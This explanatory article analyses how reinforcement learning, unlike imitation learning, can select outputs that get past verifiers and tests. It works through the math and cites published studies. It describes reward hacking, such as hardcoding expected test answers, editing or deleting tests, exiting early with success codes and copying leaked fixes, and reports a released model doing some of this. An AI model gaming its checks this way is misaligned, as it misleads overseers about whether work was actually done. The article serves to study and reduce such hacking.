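# How Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Put Pressure on AI Safeguards

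## Two ways of training a language model and the safeguards they meet

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train such models in two main ways. In imitation learning, they show the model examples, mostly text that people wrote, and adjust it until it gives those examples high probability. In reinforcement learning, they score each output the model produces and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Most current chat and coding models go through both, with imitation first.

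The difference matters because developers rely on safeguards. A safeguard is anything they use to keep a model's behaviour within limits, such as a program that grades answers, a test suite, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a monitor that reads the outputs, or a trained-in habit of refusing certain requests. Imitation learning strengthens outputs that somebody chose to put in the training data, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, which can include outputs that nobody foresaw and that scored well only because they got past a safeguard. A training process puts pressure on a safeguard to the degree that it selects such outputs, whether or not any person or model intends this.

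### The training pipeline

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text. At each position, the training signal is the token that the writer put next. The writers are authors, programmers and forum users, most of whom did not know they were supplying this signal. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

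Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective but changes the examples. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give those responses high probability. People write some of the responses, and other models generate the rest. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes an openly documented family of models, reports that this mixture became common as training recipes grew more elaborate.

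Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually follows. Lambert and colleagues credit OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) with pioneering the standard recipe of instruction tuning followed by preference training. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores are then used to train the language model. The language model can be regarded as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete output, or sequence of actions, that developers sample from the policy during training.

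Training on "human feedback" can use an AI model's judgments in place of people's. To train the helpfulness scorer for its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team queried the judge four times per pair, randomly assigned the order of the two responses, and averaged the verdicts. Shuffling the order removes a bias towards whichever response comes first, but not errors that the judge makes in either order. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a signal from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots.

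Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which checks each rollout to decide whether it earns reward. For school mathematics problems, Lambert and colleagues used a program that extracted the final number from the model's output and compared it with the answer key. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. For competition programming, DeepSeek used a compiler and predefined test cases. People supply the answer key or the tests, and typically write them before the model produces any of the outputs being checked.

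The most recent addition is training in tool-using environments, where the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how these environments are usually built. Developers take a public code repository, rewind it to just before a known bug fix, and give the model a description of the bug. They hold back a set of tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. When the model finishes, the environment runs these tests on its work and rewards it if they pass. The reward therefore often depends on tests that software maintainers wrote to protect a project from ordinary mistakes.

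The machine the model works on in such an environment may also contain the answer. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained one model on several kinds of agent task, the model retrieved the official fix from the repository's version history in some rollouts and copied a finished implementation from a leftover build directory in others. The developers deleted the leaked material. They also isolated the protected test files and restored them before scoring, so that a model's edits to the tests could not change its score.

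In practice, developers reorder and repeat these stages. Tülu 3 went from supervised fine-tuning to preference training, using a method that learns directly from the compared pairs, and then to RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 went through a small round of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, more fine-tuning, and then a second round of reinforcement learning that mixed rule-based and reward-model scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related experimental model, skipped supervised fine-tuning. Judging a particular run therefore requires knowing which stages it used and the source of the score at each.

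### A coding task that a model can pass without solving

Suppose a training task asks for a function that counts the working days between two dates. The verifier is a set of five unit tests, short programs that each run the function on one pair of dates and compare the result with an expected number. A rollout earns the reward if all five results match.

One way to pass is to write the calendar arithmetic. Another is to hardcode the answers: the function checks whether its input is one of the five pairs in the tests and, if so, returns the expected number. This second function is useless for any other dates, yet the verifier gives it full marks. (The model does need to know the expected numbers. It may find them in a visible test file, in the error message from a failed test, or in a leak of the kind that turned up in *Maco-RL*.)

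Passing the five tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and a model can pass them without doing what the designers want. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues attribute it to misspecified rewards, which fail to preserve the order in which the designers would rank the outputs. In the working-days task, a function that calculates its answers and mishandles only leap years may fail one test and earn nothing. The verifier then ranks it below the lookup table, although any user would prefer the function.

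This happened in a released product, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported in the model's system card (2025) that it occasionally returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, and that it sometimes altered the tests to match its code. The behaviour typically appeared after several failed attempts at a real solution. The model often labelled the special case in a code comment, which does not look much like concealment. User testing missed the problem because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic attributed it to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. As the developer, Anthropic is well placed to make that diagnosis, but the card's discussion of the problem does not compare the model with a version trained without reinforcement learning.

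Hardcoding answers is one of many ways a model can pass tests without solving the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies a training run with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. The resulting hacks included hardcoded answers, tests that matched the model's own wrong solution, and tests that printed values without checking them. Gui also includes deleting the tests and exiting early with a success code. A broad rule works best for counting hacks, such as the coding rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which counts hardcoding and any other way of passing the tests without solving the task.

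Applying the rule requires a more reliable check than the one that determined the reward. The monitoring study ran each solution against a separate ground-truth evaluation and labelled it a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. It needed another label for correct solutions that overwrote the tests anyway. This sorting is easy in an experiment built around a known loophole, but in an ordinary training run the test suite is often the best check available, so a hack and a real solution can look identical in the logs.

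### Why a search can behave like an adversary

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training drew 16 outputs for each question and scored each output relative to the others in its group. If 14 of the 16 outputs for the working-days task were honest code with a bug, one was correct code, and one was the lookup table, the verifier would give the last two the same score. The update would make both more likely and the 14 honest failures less likely. On a harder task, where no honest attempt succeeds, the update would make only the lookup table more likely. The lookup table would then appear more often in later samples and receive more reward.

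Training can defeat the tests even if nothing in this loop aims to. Like a human attacker trying to get past a safeguard, training tries many things and keeps those that work, so the result for the safeguard can be much the same. Antibiotics breed resistant bacteria in this way, without any bacterium intending it. Gui writes that training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates the intent behind it, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

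Reinforcement learning is a serious test of a safeguard because it involves so many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. If one output in a million triggered a flaw in the grader, training would hit that flaw about five times. Five hits may be too few to change the model much, but a programmer who wrote the tests with human colleagues in mind probably wouldn't have planned for even one.

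The comparison with an attacker is limited because a human can study a safeguard and invent an attack that nobody has tried, whereas a training update can only strengthen behaviour that appeared in a rollout. The pressure on a grader therefore depends on both what the policy produces and what the grader accepts. Imitation can also teach hardcoding if the training examples contain it, but the behaviour then comes from the choice of examples rather than from selection by a grader.

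### How verifiable rewards took over

Before reinforcement learning was applied to language models, agents trained with it on games and simulated control tasks often found strategies that maximised the measured score but violated the designer's intent. Wang and colleagues note that the field long regarded this as a theoretical curiosity. Reinforcement learning could also find admirable strategies. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues, cites move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo as one that the agent discovered on its own. Models trained to predict text seemed to avoid the problem of unintended strategies. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from late 2024, argues that a model that learns to mimic human writing is under only weak pressure to surpass human ability, and that its training does not reward planning ahead.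 The post also accepts RLHF, because it mostly steers knowledge that the model already has, and expresses concern about reinforcement learning that rewards solving hard problems. A commenter asked why RLHF should be exempt, an objection that has some force, at least for reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking, and it used those scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement-learning stage.

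Large-scale training on checkable problems became public within a few months. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model whose performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning. The same announcement mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in connection with its safety tests. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked, so calling o1 an RLVR model is partly an inference. The name RLVR came from *Tülu 3* in November 2024, where the gains were modest: the smallest model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of school mathematics problems. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* described its training method in detail and reported a far larger gain. R1-Zero, rewarded only for correct answers and correct format, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems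 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The team chose verifiable rewards for its reasoning tasks partly to avoid reward hacking, since in its experience learned reward models were hacked during large-scale training. In 2026 Gui wrote that the models behind coding agents depend mostly on verifiable rewards for training and evaluation, because these rewards scale without human judgment.

### Questions for judging a training run

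Someone who has to estimate how much pressure a run puts on its safeguards needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which outputs does each training objective make more likely, and which does it leave alone?
2. Does next-token prediction on human text leave any proxy for a model to game?
3. How capable an adversary could imitation produce without any reinforcement learning?
4. Can reinforcement learning reach exploits that the base model never samples, or does it only make rare ones common?
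5. If a task has several loopholes, which will the run find first?
6. Where do verifiers such as unit tests and answer keys fail?
7. How often do trained models actually exploit their graders?
8. When a model hardcodes the tests, is it pursuing reward, or repeating a habit that reward happened to strengthen?
9. Does a penalty for moving away from the base model keep the search within bounds?
10. Which measures reduce the pressure, and at what cost?

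## Working out what each objective reinforces

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning adjust a model with the same elementary step. Write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to an output y on some prompt. The gradient ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that y becomes more likely. The methods differ in which outputs get this step, and with what weight:

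- Imitation follows the average of ∇ log p(y) over the examples y in the training data.
- Policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, follows the average of A(y) ∇ log p(y) over outputs y that the model itself has just sampled.

Here A(y) is the advantage, which is positive if y scored above some baseline and negative if it scored below. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a mathematics model, writes six training methods in this common form. The methods differ only in where the outputs come from, what scores them, and how the score turns into a weight. For supervised fine-tuning, the weight is always 1.

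Imitation learning settles when the model's output frequencies match those in the data. If 0.1% of the examples hardcode the test answers, a model that fits the data perfectly will hardcode them 0.1% of the time, and a higher rate would fit worse. Policy gradient has no target frequency and keeps changing the model as long as some sampled outputs score better than others. Each update also changes what the model samples next.

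The policy gradient is the gradient of the average reward, which is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all outputs, where R(y) is the reward. This gradient is the sum of R(y)∇p(y). Since ∇p(y) equals p(y)∇ log p(y), that sum is the average of R(y)∇ log p(y) over the model's own samples. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so training can use any program that returns a number, including a buggy one. The model does not need to see or represent the reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward, which turns it into an advantage, makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ log p(y) over the model's own samples is zero.

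### Imitating one's own successes

Suppose the reward is 1 when the verifier accepts an output and 0 when it doesn't. Rejected outputs then add nothing to the average of R(y)∇ log p(y), so reinforcement learning applies the imitation update to the model's own accepted outputs, multiplied by the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. *DeepSeekMath* lists this as a separate training method, online rejection sampling fine-tuning, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

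*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that, after one complete round of such imitation, the new policy takes each action as often as the old policy took it in successful attempts. This interpretation holds only for a pass/fail reward at the end of the task. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) extends it to graded scores by treating a score of 0.7, for example, as a 70% chance of passing, then drawing a pass or fail once and keeping that result. This leaves the average score unchanged.

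"Success" here means only that the verifier accepted the response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask why rewarding correct answers should teach correct reasoning when a model can guess. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If so, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one, so training makes sound reasoning more common. They add that the assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning. By the same algebra, if hardcoding passes the tests more often than an honest attempt does, hardcoding has the positive advantage and training makes it more common.

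Even when the assumption holds, training can select only for what the check measures. When Wen and colleagues repeated an open training recipe on mathematics problems, the model learned to answer most of the training questions correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, for the median question among these, only about 70% of the correct responses used reasoning that a second language model judged sound. This figure is rough because the second model also makes mistakes. But once every sampled response to a question reaches the correct final answer, they all score the same, so training on the final answer alone cannot remove the remaining flawed reasoning.

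*DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that all the methods it covers treat the reward signal as fully reliable. Their weights include no term for whether the check was right. As a warning, it cites PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels are reportedly wrong, even though trained people labelled them carefully.

### How group scoring weights a rare success

Most open RLVR work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how well an output should score. GRPO drops this network and compares each output with its group, as in R1-Zero's training. It subtracts the group's average reward from the output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the output gets the resulting advantage,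 so a useless comment in an accepted program gets as much credit as the line that made it pass.

For a pass/fail reward the advantage depends on a single number. If the verifier accepts a share q of the group, the average reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). An accepted output therefore gets

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q),

and a rejected one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). At q = 1/2 these are 1 and −1. At q = 1/8 they are about 2.65 and −0.38. In the working-days task, where the verifier accepted two of 16 outputs, the correct function and the lookup table would each get 2.65, and each of the 14 honest failures would get −0.38. If the lookup table were the only one to pass, it would get √15, or about 3.87. In a group of 64, the size used for *DeepSeekMath*, a lone success under a pass/fail verifier would get about 7.9.

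The division by the standard deviation does most of this. With the average subtracted and nothing else, a lone success among 16 would have a weight of 15/16, so the division roughly quadruples it. (Some implementations estimate the standard deviation slightly differently. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage for groups of eight as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is 2.47 at q = 1/8, and in their experiments accepted outputs carried more than twice the advantage on hard prompts that they did on easy ones.)

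*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a weighted contrast between accepted and rejected outputs. It proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the reference model, a fixed copy used to measure how far the model drifts during training. In this proof, an output succeeds if the verifier accepts it.

When the verifier accepts every output in a group, or rejects every one, the rewards are all equal and the group provides no training signal. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this happens often in ordinary GRPO. DAPO, a popular variant used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it also means that a prompt on which every honest attempt fails has no influence on training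 until some output passes by other means.

### A hack that starts at one in a thousand

Suppose the base model produces a hack in 0.1% of its outputs, and the verifier always accepts it. If developers fine-tune the model on data that contains the hack at the same rate, the model will keep producing it in 0.1% of outputs on every kind of prompt.

For reinforcement learning, assume that training ends at the base policy conditioned on reward. This is the distribution that results from sampling the base model and throwing away every output that the verifier rejects. On an easy prompt, honest attempts succeed with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are honest successes and one is the hack, so the hack's share of what remains is

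0.001 / (0.001 + 0.2) ≈ 0.5%.

On a hard prompt, honest attempts succeed with probability 0.0001. Out of 10,000 outputs, one is an honest success and ten are hacks, so the share is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

The same hack starts at the same rate on both prompts, but honest success is much more common on the easy one. Conditioning removes the rejected outputs and leaves the odds of a hack to an honest success unchanged, at 1 to 200 on the easy prompt and 10 to 1 on the hard one. Honest success on the hard prompt grows from 0.01% to 9%, but the hack grows by the same factor of about 900 from a higher starting rate.

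A developer would get little warning from the reward, which reaches 100% on both prompts, or from the average hack rate. In a training set with nine easy prompts for every hard one, that average would be about 9.5%, with nearly all the hacks on the hard prompts. To estimate how much pressure a run puts on its verifier, a developer therefore needs the honest success rate on the hardest prompts as well as the frequency of the hack.

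### What the end point assumes

The conditioned base policy is reasonable to use in calculations because a pass/fail reward treats all accepted outputs the same. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the best policy for a pass/fail objective that includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model. This policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by a factor that depends only on the reward, so a hack and an honest solution with the same reward get the same factor.

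It is less clear whether training without such a penalty ends at the conditioned base policy. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that it does: under suitable regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to its starting point among those that always pass and that the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the reward alone does not single out the conditioned base policy, which it calls the filtered model. A policy that always repeats one accepted answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's whole mix of accepted answers. The two claims are compatible, since the first concerns the path that training takes and the second concerns the objective. But the argument in *RL's Razor* treats that path as a series of exact projections, while a real run takes small, noisy gradient steps.

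Those steps can change the odds. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable score for each possible output. Gradient ascent raises an accepted output's score in proportion to how often the output occurs, so common accepted outputs become even more likely relative to rare ones. On the hard prompt, this would push the hack above 91% if the honest success is also a single output. On the easy prompt, it should favour honest work, unless that work is spread across thousands of wordings, each rarer than a hack that always looks the same. The effect is weaker in real networks because what they learn from one wording carries over to similar ones.

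Dymetman shows a related collapse in an example small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are strings of three symbols, and the verifier accepts those that begin and end with the same symbol. The trained model predicts each symbol from only the one before it, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over nine accepted strings. As the weight on reward rose, the trained model first put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, then nearly all of it on one of them. The other six accepted strings, which together make up about 49% of the filtered model's probability, nearly disappeared. The strings that remained were the ones the model could represent most easily. A hack that works unchanged on every task, such as exiting early with a success code, might also be easier to represent than honest solutions, though a 27-string example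 is weak evidence about large networks.

### Shared parameters and unequal scores

The example treated each prompt as if it had its own model. In a real run, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on some of them changes behaviour on the rest. This generalisation is usually the goal of training. In the run that Wen and colleagues analysed, performance on competition problems outside the training set rose from the early stages. But a hack can spread to other prompts in the same way. Suppose updates on hard prompts raise the hack's rate on easy prompts from 0.1% to 10%, while honest success there stays at 20%. After conditioning on reward, the hack would then make up a third of the accepted outputs on easy prompts instead of 0.5%.

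Sharing between prompts can also favor the honest solution. If practice on easy prompts raises honest success on the hard prompt from 0.0001 to 0.01 before the hack becomes common, the hack's share of accepted outputs there falls from 91% to about 9%. The order of prompts could therefore matter a good deal, but the calculation doesn't include order or training time. At the original success rates, a group of 16 outputs on the hard prompt has less than a 2% chance of containing any accepted output, so a short run might never reinforce either the hack or the honest solution.

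The example also assumed that the verifier accepts every correct solution. Real verifiers reject some good work, and a hack aimed directly at the check may pass more reliably. Each round of conditioning multiplies the odds of the hack relative to honest work by the ratio of their acceptance rates, so a small difference compounds. Suppose the verifier always accepts the hack but accepts correct honest work only 90% of the time. On the easy prompt, the hack starts 200 times rarer than honest success, but the two are equally common after about 50 rounds, and with enough further rounds nearly all outputs are hacks. A base model that starts out more likely to produce honest work delays this result but doesn't prevent it.

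Lyu and colleagues state the corresponding rule for GRPO. An output pattern becomes more common, on average, only if the verifier accepts outputs with that pattern more often than the rest of the group. For example, a hack that passes 30% of the time can spread while honest attempts pass 10% of the time, but it will become less common once they pass 50%. A more reliable hack can likewise displace a less reliable one if the policy still samples the more reliable one.

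### Where common training methods fall

Most training methods fall somewhere between copying people and searching against a verifier. Where a method falls depends on who generates the samples and what selects the ones that training reinforces.

| Method | Who generates the samples | What selects them | Do the samples change as the model learns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on human answers | People | The people who write and choose the answers | No |
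| Distillation | Another model, usually a stronger one | Whoever picks that model and filters its answers, plus whatever shaped it in its own training | No |
| Fine-tuning on filtered samples | An earlier, fixed version of the model | A check, such as a match with the answer key | No, unless developers repeat the sampling |
| Preference optimization on fixed pairs | Usually an earlier version of the model, sometimes other models | People, an AI judge or a rule, choosing the better of two | No |
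| RLHF | The current model | A reward model trained on comparisons | Yes |
| RLVR | The current model | A verifier | Yes |

Distillation uses the imitation objective, but it can pass on behavior that another model learned through reinforcement learning. In the usual arrangement, described by Shen and colleagues, a weaker model trains on high-quality responses written by a stronger one. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model on the outputs of a copy that had been through RLVR. The fine-tuned model nearly matched the RLVR model's accuracy on two competition tests without any reinforcement learning of its own. If the RLVR model had learned to hardcode tests, and nobody had filtered its outputs, the fine-tuned model would have learned to do the same from ordinary examples. Finding the pressures that shaped a distilled model therefore requires examining its teacher's training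 run.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples also looks like imitation in the code, but the verifier selects the samples. One complete round gives the same result as the worked example, with hack rates of 0.5% on the easy prompt and 91% on the hard one. Wen and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers as a round of RLVR optimization on samples from an earlier model.

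Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best-known method for preference optimization on fixed pairs. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) contrasts it with RLHF because DPO needs no separate reward model. Its update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. The weight on a pair is large while the model ranks the two outputs wrongly and shrinks as the model learns to separate them. DPO directly reinforces a hack only if the hack is in the pairs and a judge preferred it, and developers can read the pairs before training starts.

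Developers can't inspect all the samples before training if the current model generates them as it trains. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from a fixed model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the version with fresh samples pulled clearly ahead later. DeepSeek's explanation is that the samples barely differ while the model is still close to its starting point, then diverge as it changes. Fresh samples work better because they let the model build on its latest successes. For the same reason, a hack too rare to appear in any sample taken before training can become common later in the run, and an inspection of early samples would miss it.

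## Checking whether next-token prediction leaves a proxy to game

Pretraining never samples from the model, so a hack cannot become more common there by appearing in samples and earning reward. The score could still have a flaw, like an exam that is fixed in advance but that students can beat without learning the subject because the longest answer is usually right. Whether next-token prediction has such a flaw depends first on its loss, the number that training reduces.

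### Why only the data's own frequencies minimise the loss

Write d(x) for how often a text x occurs in the source of the training data and, as before, p(x) for the probability that the model gives it. The log loss on x is −log p(x), which is small if the model gave the text a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The expected loss is the average over texts from the source:

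L(p) = Σ d(x) · (−log p(x)).

Since −log p(x) equals −log d(x) + log(d(x)/p(x)), this average splits into two parts:

L(p) = H(d) + KL(d‖p).

H(d) is the entropy of the data, the average of −log d(x). The model cannot change this term, so even one that matched the data's frequencies exactly would have this much loss. KL(d‖p) is the KL divergence from the data to the model, the average of log(d(x)/p(x)). It cannot be negative. For every positive u, log u is at most u − 1, so the average of log(p(x)/d(x)) is at most Σp(x) − Σd(x), which is at most zero. Equality requires p(x) = d(x) for every text, so the true distribution is the only minimum. The same result holds for next-token prediction. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the token losses add up to the document's loss.

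Suppose 80% of the code files that open with a certain comment continue with a calculation of working days, and the other 20% with a lookup table. The table below compares four models by expected log loss and by a cruder score, the chance that a continuation sampled from the model matches the kind in the file.

| Probability the model gives to calculation | Expected log loss (bits) | Chance of a match |
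|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 68% |
| 99% | 1.34 | 79.4% |
| 100% | infinite | 80% |

The model that copies the 80–20 split has the lowest log loss, equal to the entropy of the split. The 99% model's overconfidence adds 0.62 bits of KL divergence to its loss. Under the matching score, the best model never writes the lookup table, although a fifth of the files contain one. Statisticians call log loss a strictly proper scoring rule because only the true probabilities give the best expected score.

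The model also cannot change the text it is scored against. In a coding environment, a model may be able to edit the tests that decide its reward, but in pretraining the text was written before the model predicts it, and the model's predictions do not become context for later tokens. A model therefore cannot pick an easy opening to make the rest of a document more predictable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls a predictor myopic if it makes each output the best available prediction and does not use early outputs to make later ones easier. The pretraining loss does not reward using early outputs this way.

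There is some evidence that real models behave as the derivation suggests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be well calibrated, meaning that answers to which the model assigns a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. If a model gave its likelier outputs too much probability as a group, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should find that correction. The paper also reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

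### The text is a proxy for what designers want

Developers want correct answers and working code, but a perfect predictor of text produces these only as often as the text contains them. The text is therefore a proxy for what they want, like the five unit tests in the working-days task.

Hubinger and colleagues compare pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole procedure that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training data. In an example they take from Christiano and colleagues, a thief steals a diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. A prediction that the footage will show a diamond is correct whether or not the diamond is still there.

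According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical framework by Kalai and Vempala counts a statement as a fact if the document distribution can produce it, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the framework would count Wikipedia's errors as facts and any true statement missing from Wikipedia as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that real base models do repeat errors from their training text. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues think it plausible that models trained on human writing also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

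Training does not widen this gap, because any departure from the data's frequencies raises the loss. But people can exploit the gap by adding pages to the training data to change which predictions score well. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that nobody has adversarially curated their dataset. Their proposed system would also record most source text as a claim that somebody made, with details such as source and date, so that it could learn what people say without learning that it is true. So far they have specified this labelling only as a requirement and have not provided an algorithm for it.

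### Errors that come from too little data

The derivation averaged over the whole source, but training uses only a finite sample. On that sample, a model gets the lowest loss by memorising the documents and giving every other text zero probability. This is the closest thing to a loophole in the loss, and developers can detect it by measuring the loss on text held out of training.

Shortcuts are harder to detect, because a rule that fails only in unusual cases can also do well on held-out text. Kalai and colleagues use the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text. A model could answer "lead" because lead objects are usually heavy, a pattern that would help it on most other text.

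Some errors would remain even if every training document were true and the model took no shortcuts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Suppose the training data don't include a person's birthday, but text in that context always gives a date. The model then minimizes its expected loss, at about 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 dates equal probability, and a date sampled from that distribution is wrong 364 times out of 365. The probabilities represent the uncertainty correctly, but the reader sees only a single date with no sign of doubt.

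Their general result connects generating text to classifying it. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

share of generated errors ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous ones) − (miscalibration).

If the data never mention a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the correct date from the wrong ones. The misclassification rate is then close to one half, and the second term is tiny because each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so nearly every date the model generates is wrong. The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would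 predict the text badly.

Log loss does not reward the wrong dates, since any probability on them is taken away from the right one. But a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else rewards guessing, because a guess has some chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is 9 points at t = 0.9. A guess with probability c of being right then scores c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if c is greater than t.

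Confident guessing can therefore begin as a statistical error in pretraining and persist because later graders reward it. The claim about graders rests on the scoring argument and the survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not test it by training models under both scoring rules.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The derivation also assumed that the outcome was settled before the model predicted it, which fails if people act on the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such cases, notes that a prediction can cause itself to fail or to come true. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked. Hubinger and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a model predicts that the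 stock market will fall, and it falls because the model's users sell.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) handles this by letting the data distribution depend on the deployed model. Write d_p for the distribution that results from deploying model p. The expected loss becomes

L(p) = H(d_p) + KL(d_p‖p),

and the entropy is no longer a constant. A model can now reduce its loss by making the world easier to predict.

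Suppose that publishing a 50% chance of a market fall leaves the chance at 50%, while publishing a 90% chance sets off enough selling to raise it to 90%. Both forecasts are exactly right once published, and both are what *Performative Prediction* calls stable, meaning that each is the best prediction for the data that its own publication produces. But once those effects count, the 90% forecast has the lower expected loss, about 0.47 bits compared with 1 bit. If the data did not react to the model, any stable forecast would also be optimal, so one stable forecast could not have a lower loss than another.

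Whether training favours the second forecast depends on how the forecast's effects feed back into development. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that new recommender systems and traffic predictors learn from data that earlier models influenced. If each round of training treats the latest data as fixed, it rewards only a better fit to those data, and either forecast can persist. If developers deploy several models and keep the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate, they select for forecasts that influence outcomes. Forecasts are then rewarded as actions, even if developers still measure accuracy with log loss.

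Ordinary pretraining does not select for predictions that influence their own outcomes, because the model's predictions never affected the historical text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training on this text does not discourage such influence either, since the text contains no case where a prediction should have affected the outcome and didn't. How a pretrained model would forecast events that depend on its forecast is therefore determined by how it generalises, not by the loss alone. They worry that a capable model might look for self-fulfilling forecasts, and that highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones. They present this as a plausible danger and do not report a model doing it.

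Hubinger and colleagues consider asking for predictions about a world in which people had agreed to ignore the model's output if a random draw said so. Other AI systems might still anticipate the output and act on it, so the researchers favour predictions of worlds without any powerful AI. That would rule out many forecasts that people want.

Bengio and colleagues propose to address the same problem by making training updates depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their bound on the risk assumes that such predictors are rare to begin with and does not cover misuse or an agent that someone builds around the predictor.

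### Whether a predictor could contain a goal-directed subroutine

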